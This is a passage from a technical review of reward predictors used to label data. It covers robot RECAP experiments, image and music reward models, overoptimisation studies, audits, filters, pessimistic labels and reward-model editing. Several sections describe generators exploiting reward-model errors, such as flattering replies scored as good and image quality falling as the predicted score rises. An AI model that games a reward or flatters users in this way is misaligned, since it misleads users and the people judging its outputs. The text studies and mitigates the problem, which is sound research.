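| Make a double espresso | 200 seconds | 414 autonomous, 429 with corrections |
| Fold, label and stack a cardboard box | 600 seconds | 600 autonomous and 360 with corrections per round |

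Amin and colleagues compared the final policies with two earlier pretrained models, with π\*0.6 before any task-specific training, and with π\*0.6 after fine-tuning on demonstrations. The last comparison is the most useful because it shows what the robots' own experience added. On varied laundry and espresso, throughput (successful completions per hour) more than doubled, and the failure rate fell by about half. On T-shirts and shorts, the success rate had little room to improve, but throughput still rose. Final success rates exceeded 90% on every task except varied laundry.

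The company makes a stronger claim about espresso in its announcement, saying that the success rate more than doubled. If the final rate was above 90%, failures would have fallen from over 50% to under 10%, a drop of far more than half. The paper's claim is safer to repeat. The company also ran the espresso robot for 13 hours, which is good evidence of endurance, but it didn't compare that run with anything.

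The effect of each round varied by task. On T-shirts and shorts, the first round raised the success rate above 90% and the second mainly made the robot faster, for a total throughput gain of 50%. On boxes, throughput fell after the first round, then doubled in the second, while the success rate rose in both. In another test, the robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar centred and facing up, from a starting position where the baseline often failed. After two rounds of 600 attempts, it succeeded 97% of the time. The 2025 paper's main text attributes this to autonomous practice alone, but its appendix also lists 658 correction episodes for the experiment.

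Amin and colleagues also tried using the value function on the T-shirt data with advantage-weighted regression, which Korbak and colleagues had tried in pretraining, and with a version of PPO. Both had much lower throughput than RECAP, but they also started from a model pretrained without advantage labels, which may explain part of the gap. Leaving out the autonomous attempts also lowered throughput.

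None of these experiments keeps the first value function while the policy receives new data. The gain from each round could therefore come from the new attempts or the retrained predictor, and we can't tell how much the retraining contributed. *ViVa* (2026) does show that the quality of the predictor matters. Over three real tasks, two rounds of RECAP gave an average success rate of 63.3% with a standard value function and 80.0% with one built from a video-generation model, compared with 40.0% and 46.7% for the two imitation baselines. Every success rate on an individual task is a multiple of 10%, which suggests few trials.

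### Independent tests

Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *SimPT*, tested RECAP at the Chinese company Meituan on seven simulated tasks, with 1,400 trials per method. Fine-tuning on demonstrations gave a success rate of 67.3%, and RECAP gave 76.5%. HG-DAgger, which imitates expert corrections and uses no success or failure labels, reached 82.1%. A scripted expert with full knowledge of the simulator supplied the corrections, which probably made imitation look better than it would with human operators. RECAP's success rate fell to 66.6% when the corrections started from snapshots taken at fixed intervals instead of at stages of the task.

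The Meituan team traced part of the problem to a value function labeling its own training data. In one recovery, the predicted value rose before the gripper had closed on the object, possibly because the model had memorized how the episode ended. The team therefore applied the remedy suggested earlier for SteerLM, splitting the data into five parts, and also smoothed the predictions over time. Together, these changes raised the success rate in simulation by 2.9 points (95% interval 0.4 to 5.4). On a real robot that plugs in a network cable, successes rose from 18 to 24 out of 25.

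In *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data*, Kripner and Straka (2026) found no benefit. Their simulated arm moves a chess king between two named squares. They added 1,000 of the policy's own attempts to 1,000 demonstrations and tested each version on 1,000 trials, which gives a margin of error of about three percentage points either way.

| Training data | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 29.9% |
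| Successful attempts added, no labels | 32.9% |
| All attempts added, labels from the value function | 30.0% |
| All attempts added, labels from a value function that had not seen them | 31.3% |
| All attempts added, each labelled by its outcome alone | 29.8% |

The policy learned what the label meant. In the version with outcome labels, it succeeded 30% of the time when the request was "positive", 26% with no label and 24% when it was "negative". Adding failed attempts may have made the policy worse overall, and the label may only have made up for that loss. A large value function did no better than chance at telling successes from failures in held-out attempts, so Kripner and Straka used a smaller one.

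Their threshold may also have been too lenient to help much. It labelled as "positive" 72% of the moments in successful attempts and 48% of those in failed ones. If half the movements in a situation have the label, requesting it can at most double any movement's frequency. Amin and colleagues' description of the threshold is ambiguous, because the main text mentions a 30th percentile, while the appendix aims for about 30% of the demonstration data above the threshold. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), which uses RECAP as a baseline for 96 robots, sets the threshold at the 70th percentile.

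These tests also leave out parts of the original method. Kripner and Straka used one task, one training run per setting and an automatic coach instead of a human one. Like the fleet study, they skipped pretraining with advantage labels. *RePO-VLA* (2026) notes that the official code and model were not available when it was submitted. For comparison, it adapts RLinf's *RECAP*, an open-source version, and tests only training on a fixed dataset. *Meituan-Robotics-0* (2026) trains its policy only on successful attempts, leaving out the failures that RECAP was meant to learn from. The failure to improve on demonstrations in the chess task is therefore a reason for caution about simplified versions of RECAP, but it doesn't refute the full method.

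### What a success signal adds

When a robot acts on a mistaken prediction, the result can expose the mistake. Suppose the value function overrates the bad grip on the coffee holder. The policy then uses that grip more often, more attempts fail, and the next value function learns to rate the grip lower. People still have to mark each attempt as a success or failure, but they don't need to know which movement caused a failure.

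A flattering reply to a business plan has no such check. The user may be delighted with it and not discover the arithmetic mistake for months, if ever. New ratings would correct the predictor only if the raters noticed the mistake.

Speed is even easier to measure, because timing a task doesn't require a human rater. But success in these tasks still depends partly on human judgement. For laundry, annotators assess how well the item is folded and where the robot puts it, and these criteria are combined into one verdict. A robot that folds shirts quickly and neatly can still stretch the fabric, and if the criteria don't cover stretching, further rounds of practice won't penalize it.

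## How a fixed predictor comes to disagree with the intended preferences

A frozen predictor always gives the same rating to the same prompt and response. If its ratings don't match what people want, either something else has changed or the ratings were wrong from the start and nobody noticed. Some causes of disagreement can be detected in the data, while others can be found only by asking people again what they prefer.

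| Source of disagreement | Example | Visible without new human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Errors present from the start | Raters missed the arithmetic mistake in the business plan, so the predictor scores flattering replies highly | Very little, unless someone writes test replies with known faults |
| Unlabelled data unlike the rated data | Raters saw short chat replies, but the unlabelled set contains long legal answers | That the two sets differ, but not whether the ratings are wrong |
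| New outputs from an improving generator | After training on its own replies, a chat model writes in a polished style that no rater has seen | That the outputs have changed, and sometimes that their scores have bunched together |
| Changes in what people want | Users who once enjoyed enthusiastic praise grow tired of it | Nothing, because the replies and their scores stay the same |

A simple way to find a difference between the rated and unrated data is to train a classifier to tell them apart. If it succeeds, the two sets differ, though the difference may be harmless, such as more commas in one set. New outputs from the generator matter only if the predictor has to score them, as in SteerLM's second round of training.

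### Errors present from the start

*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open reward models on pairs of answers, one sound and one with a deliberate fault. Most of the pairs concern law, policy and compliance. For these, two New York attorneys drafted or revised the questions and sound answers, GPT-5-mini rewrote each answer to add one fault while keeping its length and structure, and law students then reviewed the pairs. The remaining pairs come from an existing benchmark of general instructions.

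The reward models preferred the sound answer in 67.5% to 84.1% of the test pairs, where guessing would give 50%. They did much worse on particular faults. One model with 3 billion parameters averaged 74%, but it preferred the sound answer only 21% of the time when the faulty one had lost its caveats. A preference-conditioned model trained on this model's labels would probably learn that good legal advice has no caveats. Larger models were not reliably better. One with 20 billion parameters averaged 79.9%, while another with 3 billion averaged 82.8%.

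Tests like these need no new ratings, because whoever adds the fault knows which answer has it. But they only find errors someone thought to test for. Ratings held back from the original data can reveal other errors, though not ones the raters made.

### Image predictors and newer generators

HPSv3 is a reward model that estimates how much people will like an image made from a text prompt. Many of the image pairs it was trained on came from older generators such as SDXL. *HPSv3++* (2026) examines how well HPSv3 works on images from newer generators and from generators partway through reinforcement learning, then adapts it to both.

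The researchers made the newer images with Qwen-Image, whose outputs were not in HPSv3's training data. They generated six images for each of about 185,000 prompts. Annotators picked the best and worst of the six, once for how well the image followed the prompt and once for how it looked. The table shows how often each version of the predictor matched the annotators' choices.

| Predictor | Original HPSv3 test set | Qwen-Image, looks | Qwen-Image, following the prompt |
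|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv3 | 76.9% | 74.5% | 73.3% |
| HPSv3 rebuilt on a newer vision-language model | 77.6% | 67.2% | 67.4% |
| The same, after training on the new human choices | 76.5% | 74.7% | 79.8% |
| The same, after also adapting to unlabelled images | 86.7% | 79.1% | 88.1% |

The rebuilt version loses about ten points on Qwen-Image's pictures, while the original loses two to four. The data cleaning could explain this difference. The researchers discarded a pair if the original HPSv3 and a second model both disagreed with the annotator, which removed some of HPSv3's mistakes from its test. Cleaning cut the number of pairs about looks from roughly 164,000 to 117,000. If this filter had caused the entire reduction, HPSv3's accuracy would have been 53% before cleaning, compared with 74.5% after. The researchers also removed bad prompts and duplicates, so its accuracy before cleaning was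 probably somewhere between those two figures.

The newer generator accounts for only part of the loss. Qwen-Image produced both images in every new pair, and such pairs are probably harder to rank than pairs from a strong and a weak generator. The new annotators also answered two separate questions, whereas annotators for earlier datasets gave one overall preference.

The researchers then trained three generators with reinforcement learning, using either HPSv3 or the adapted predictor, HPSv3++, as the reward. GenEval automatically checks whether an image contains what the prompt describes, such as the right number of objects.

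| Generator | GenEval at the start | HPSv3 as reward, best / after 500 steps | HPSv3++ as reward, best / after 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 0.869 | 0.871 / 0.803 | 0.873 / 0.831 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.870 | 0.893 / 0.825 | 0.908 / 0.903 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.947 | 0.970 / 0.970 | 0.976 / 0.968 |

With HPSv3 as the reward, FLUX's GenEval score, which measures how often images match their prompts, rose for 200 steps and then fell below its starting value. Over the whole run, an automatic score for visual appeal rose from 6.00 to 6.51. GenEval doesn't depend on the reward model, so anyone tracking it could have detected the drop without human ratings.

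HPSv3++ delayed or reduced the decline but did not eliminate it. CLIPScore, another automatic measure of how well an image matches its prompt, fell further with HPSv3++ than with HPSv3 on both FLUX and Qwen-Image. But when twelve annotators compared Qwen-Image pictures for 100 prompts, they chose the version trained with HPSv3++ 77.5% of the time. The researchers used fairly aggressive training settings for Qwen-Image and note that the visual differences were less obvious under milder ones.

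### What the spread of scores reveals

If the predictor gives nearly the same score to eight images generated from one prompt, either the images are equally good or the predictor can't distinguish them. *HPSv3++* treats a small standard deviation within such a group as a sign that the images are unlike the predictor's training data. Training on the Qwen-Image choices doubled the average spread for Qwen-Image groups, from 2.79 to 5.63, but hardly changed it for Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older generator already covered by the predictor's training (3.53 to 3.65). During reinforcement learning, the spread of HPSv3's scores fell from 1.07 to 0.82.

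The spread of the predictor's scores is easy to compute, but it is an ambiguous warning sign. Reinforcement learning makes a generator's images more alike, so even a perfect predictor's scores would bunch together. Doubling every score would also double the spread without changing the rankings. A shrinking spread is therefore a good reason to send those images to human raters, whose answers are still needed to check the predictor.

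The adaptation has two stages. In the first, the predictor learns from 191,466 of the new human choices without forgetting the old ones. At each step, the researchers compute one gradient from new pairs, g_new, and another from old pairs, g_ref. If the two conflict, meaning their inner product is negative or zero, they remove the conflicting part:

g = g_new − (g_new · g_ref / |g_ref|²) g_ref

If the new pairs give a gradient of (3, −1) and the old ones give (0, 1), the predictor is updated with (3, 0), so it learns what it can from the new pairs without undoing what it learned from the old ones.

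The second stage adds 53,742 groups of unlabelled images from four generators, some of them sampled at different points in reinforcement learning. The predictor also receives a number showing how far that training has progressed and an estimate of the generator's capability inferred from the images. One part of the loss, −log(1 + spread), rewards a wider spread within each group. Other parts rank images from different generators against each other and keep the spread bounded. Human choices about how images look stay in the training data throughout.

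The training loss rewards a wide spread, so a wide spread after training is weak evidence of better judgement. With Qwen-Image's pictures fixed, changing only the number for training progress raised the average spread from 0.99 to 1.21. In a separate test, accuracy on the original test set stayed at about 77.5% when the spread was pushed up for 3,000 steps, but fell from 77.3% to 75.5% when the spread was pushed down.

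The ten-point jump on the original test set in the second stage may have come from learning to rank generators against each other. If that test set contains many pairs from different generators, this would help a lot even if the predictor had not become better at judging individual images. The researchers also did not report a run that trained for as long on the human choices without the unlabelled images. On two older benchmarks, HPSv3++ was slightly less accurate than HPSv3 (66.0% against 66.8%, and 70.5% against 72.2%).

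A reward predictor that takes training progress as an input can give the same image two different scores depending on the number entered, so "quality 8" would have two meanings. Keeping that number fixed while labelling a dataset avoids this.

### Confident errors in music ratings

A predictor can be fairly accurate on unfamiliar data and still be badly overconfident. Ma, Xia and colleagues (2026) found this in *CMI-RewardBench* with a reward model for generated music. People had compared 4,027 pairs of clips, and Qwen3-Omni, a model that can process audio, had compared about 110,000 others. They trained the reward model on Qwen3-Omni's labels first and then fine-tuned it on human labels.

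After training to convergence on the predicted labels, the reward model agreed with people on 71.0% of the 500 test pairs for musicality. But its cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident mistakes, was at times above 1.2 on the human-labelled pairs, compared with 0.693 for guessing 50% every time. A model that is right 71% of the time has a cross-entropy of 0.60 if it always reports 71% confidence, and 1.23 if it always reports 98.5%. The loss stayed stable on held-out pairs with Qwen3-Omni's labels, so a check against predicted labels would not have revealed the problem.

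Ma and colleagues then used label smoothing, which replaces a target y of 0 or 1 with

ỹ = (1 − ε)y + ε/2.

With ε = 0.2, the reward model learns to give the preferred clip a probability of 90% instead of 100%.

| Training | Musicality | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 75.0% | 69.3% |
| Predicted labels, then human labels | 75.2% | 71.0% |
| Predicted labels with smoothing, then human labels | 77.8% | 74.0% |

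The predicted labels added nearly three points for musicality with smoothing, but almost nothing without it. The evidence for smoothing is weaker than it looks in the table, because the smoothed version also trained for only 1.5 passes over the predicted labels, and stopping early reduces overconfidence too. The difference between 75.2% and 77.8% is also only 13 of 500 pairs. When annotators rated the test set again, they agreed with the original musicality labels only 75.2% of the time, so all three results are close to the limit of what the labels can measure.

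The music data also show that consistency is weak evidence of correctness. Qwen3-Omni gave the same musicality answer in 94.4% of cases when asked twice, but it agreed with people on only 60.4% of test pairs. It also favoured whichever clip came second. Ma and colleagues therefore asked about each of 129,545 pairs in both orders and kept only consistent answers, which removed about 11% of the musicality labels. This filter removes answers that change with clip order, but it keeps errors that Qwen3-Omni makes in both orders.

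Smoothing can correct the overconfidence that makes averaging over labels pointless, but it can't correct a bias. In the business-plan example, the predictor is biased but not overconfident. Smoothing with ε = 0.2 lowers its correct 80% for helpful replies (H) to 74% and leaves its mistaken 50% for flattering ones (F) unchanged, so the share of helpful replies among "good" ones falls from 61.5% to 59.7%.

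### Overoptimisation

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, is the standard account of what happens when a generator is optimised against a fixed predictor. Human ratings would have been too expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. They used its choices to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each small model and tracked the large model's score.

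They optimised in two ways. Best-of-n sampling generates n replies and keeps the one with the highest predicted score. The other method was reinforcement learning. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the original one, so that d measures how far the output has moved. The gain in the true score followed

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

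with separate values of α and β for each method. The gain first rises and then falls. Take best-of-n with made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.2. The true score peaks at d = 2.5, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 replies, and the whole gain has gone by d = 5. The predicted score goes on rising, so it gives no warning of the peak.

Larger reward models and more training comparisons raised the peak true score. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. In reinforcement learning, a KL penalty raised the predicted score at a given KL divergence from the initial policy but did not improve the true score.

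Later studies revised some of these findings. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used a similar set-up with several reward models. Taking the lowest of their scores, or subtracting a penalty for disagreement, nearly eliminated the decline in best-of-n sampling. In reinforcement learning, the same methods nearly eliminated it when combined with a small KL penalty, so the KL penalty did prove useful. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) reaches a less optimistic conclusion, because reward models in an ensemble often share errors that a generator can still exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found similar declines even in DPO and related methods.

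These results are for generators that search for high scores, and the formulas may not hold for a model that imitates replies with a requested score. The earlier limit on conditioning still allows a rough comparison. If a tenth of existing replies have the requested label, the KL divergence is at most log 10, or 2.3. Best-of-n sampling reaches that divergence at about n = 26, where d is 1.5, well before the peak in the made-up example. If only one reply in a thousand has the label, the limit on d is 2.6, just past the peak. This suggests that ordinary requests carry little risk of overoptimisation and extreme ones carry more, subject to the same caveats as the limit itself.

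### When people change their minds

There is much less evidence on changes in what people want. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes et al., 2024) presents a version of DPO that gives older comparisons less weight, but the change in preferences was simulated. The guidelines for the new Qwen-Image annotations required annotators to mark down over-smoothed skin and obvious signs of AI generation. People may care more about these flaws now that they have seen so many generated pictures. But the images, questions and guidelines changed together, so the *HPSv3++* data can't show whether people's tastes changed too.

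A direct test would have people rate the same responses again a year later. It would need a baseline, because people disagree even when nothing has changed. In the music study, a second set of ratings matched the first about 75% of the time. If agreement fell to 70% after a year, with 500 pairs in each comparison, chance alone could explain the drop. Detecting small changes in preference therefore requires thousands of repeated ratings, or a way to look only at the kinds of response where a change seems likely.

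A change in preferences can also make the predictor wrong for some users and not others. If programmers come to want shorter answers while students still want long ones, the average rating may hardly change. The predictor can't represent this difference unless its input shows who is asking.

### Auditing the predicted labels

A fresh sample of human ratings is the only check that works for all four sources of disagreement. A few hundred ratings are enough to estimate the overall error rate, but a random sample can easily miss errors on rare kinds of response. If flattering replies make up 2% of the data, a random sample of 400 contains about eight of them. A better sample combines random examples with examples from groups that look suspicious, such as replies much longer than the rated ones or images whose scores have bunched together.

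An audit can also repair the labels. Suppose the predictor gives flattering replies a 50% chance of being good, but people rate 100 of them and call only 20 good. One can lower the predicted chance for all flattering replies to 20% and label the data again. With 100 ratings, the true figure could be anywhere from about 12% to 28%. Across that range, the "good" model would produce helpful replies 74% to 87% of the time, up from 61.5% before the audit. The rating would take an afternoon, but the repair depends on someone being able to identify flattering replies reliably.

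The audit mostly takes human time. One rating per example is not enough to call a label wrong, because people often disagree. Several people should rate each audited response, with enough time and expertise to find an arithmetic mistake that the original raters missed.

### Filters and ensembles

Another option is to drop predicted labels that look unreliable. *LEASE* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) does this for simulated robots. It starts with 100 labelled pairs of movements, generates more pairs with a learned model of the robot's surroundings, and labels those with an ensemble of three reward models. It keeps a new pair only if the three models' average probability for the predicted winner exceeds a threshold (0.85 or 0.95, depending on the task) and their individual probabilities differ little.

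On three tasks with a simulated hand, the predicted labels were right 85.4% of the time without any filter, 86.0% with the confidence threshold alone, 85.1% with the disagreement threshold alone, and 87.4% with both. The paper's text reports improvements of up to 6.9%, but the largest in its table is 3.4 percentage points. The average gain of two points is modest given that it requires three times as many reward models, though the extra computation is small when each example needs only one label.

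The effect on the robots varied with the training algorithm. On the walking and running tasks, the average score with one algorithm rose from 59.4 to 64.4, almost the same as with 2,000 human-labelled pairs (64.5). With another algorithm, it rose only from 65.2 to 66.4, while 2,000 labelled pairs gave 77.9. LEASE keeps retraining its reward models on the labels that pass the filter, so this is not a test of filtering with a frozen predictor.

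Liu and colleagues bound the reward model's error by a sum that includes ηΩ, where η is the share of predicted labels that are wrong and Ω is the largest possible loss on one pair. More unlabelled data shrinks another part of the sum but not ηΩ. A filter can lower η, but they point out that a strict one also narrows the data, which can make the reward model worse.

A filter can remove an entire kind of reply. With a threshold of 0.8 and the original predictions of 80% for helpful replies (H) and 50% for flattering ones (F), the filter removes every flattering reply, and the model learns to write only helpful ones. But suppose the predictor wrongly gives F a 90% chance of being good, and the threshold is 0.85. The filter now removes every helpful reply and keeps the flattering ones, which raises the share of the model's "good" replies that flatter from 53% to 100%. Filters work when the predictor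 is unsure about the cases it gets wrong, but the music experiment shows that it is sometimes confident about them.

### Pessimistic labels

Instead of dropping an uncertain label, one can lower it. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-pessimistic Reinforcement Learning*, label an unlabelled example with

ĉ = r̂(x, y) − z · Δ(x, y),

where r̂ is the predicted reward, Δ is its standard error, and z sets the degree of caution. Suppose two replies have predicted scores of 8.0 and 8.5, with standard errors of 0.2 and 2. With z = 1.96, their labels become 7.6 and 4.6. The second reply loses its lead because the predictor has seen too little like it.

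Zhu and colleagues estimate the reward by first fitting a flexible model, a random forest, to the labelled examples. They then fit a simpler model to the forest's predictions on the unlabelled examples and add a correction learned from the forest's errors on the labelled ones. If the forest is fairly accurate, the correction and its uncertainty are both small, so the labels don't have to be very pessimistic. This resembles repairing labels with an audit, except that the correction comes from the original ratings.

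Zhu and colleagues apply their method to a brain implant for Parkinson's disease, which has to choose between a stronger and a weaker current. The implant records brain signals every second, but the reward, a clinical score of how slowly the patient moves rather than a preference, arrives only every two minutes. They fitted models to one patient's recordings and used them to simulate 160 labelled moments and 19,200 unlabelled ones. The average total reward, where closer to zero is better, was −1,198 with labelled data alone, −1,166 with ordinary predicted labels and −1,124 with pessimistic ones. Giving every unlabelled moment the lowest estimated reward did worst, at −1,205, so too much pessimism can be worse than discarding the unlabelled data.

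The theory requires the labelled data to cover the situations and actions that the best policy would produce, and the labelled and unlabelled data together to cover those of every policy. Zhu and colleagues prove their results for a policy that maximises reward, where lowering an action's label only makes the policy less likely to choose it. In a preference-conditioned model, lowering labels also changes what they mean. A high label means "good and familiar", which makes a request for 9 safer, but a low label means "bad or unfamiliar", so someone who requests a 3 may get an excellent but unusual reply. Original writing is likely to be affected most, because it is both unlike the rated data and sometimes very good.

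Pessimism also requires the predictor to be uncertain where it is wrong. If a thousand raters enjoyed the praise and missed the arithmetic mistake, the predictor's standard error for flattering replies is tiny, so the pessimistic label stays high.

### Editing or retraining the predictor

When an audit has identified a specific error, it may be possible to remove it without retraining. Many reward models compute their score as r = w · h, where h is a list of numbers that represents the prompt and response, and w is a list of weights. In *HARVE*, Liu and colleagues take pairs in which the reward model preferred the faulty answer and average the difference in h between the faulty and the sound one. This gives a direction for each kind of fault. They then subtract the part of w that lies along those directions:

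w_new = w − αPw

P projects onto the directions for the chosen faults, and α sets the strength of the edit. At α = 1, a change in h along those directions no longer affects the score.

The edit raised the eight reward models' average rate of preferring the sound answer from 62% to 86% on the faults that Liu and colleagues targeted, according to their table (their text gives a slightly smaller gain). Fine-tuning on the same examples mixed with general preference data reached 70% at best. The edit needs few examples and almost no computation, but it can remove something useful. Three of the eight models got slightly worse on faults that weren't targeted, and one model's accuracy on hard mathematical pairs fell from 36% to 29%. An edit also can't make a reward model check arithmetic if nothing in h represents whether the arithmetic is right.

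Retraining the predictor on new ratings fixes the widest range of disagreements but takes the most work. The first stage of adapting HPSv3 took only about two hours on eight H200 chips, but it depended on roughly 300,000 human choices, of which about 212,000 remained after cleaning. RECAP retrains its predictor after each round, but recording whether each attempt succeeded takes much less work than comparing images.

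Both an edit and a full retraining change the predictor's scores, so the whole unlabelled set needs new labels and the preference-conditioned model has to be trained again. Otherwise, an 8 from the old predictor and an 8 from the new one would mean different things in the same dataset. Running a small audit every few months and retraining only when the ratings have clearly diverged takes less work than retraining on a fixed schedule alone, and it keeps the meaning of a requested score stable for longer. A new generator or a new source of unlabelled data should trigger an audit straight away.
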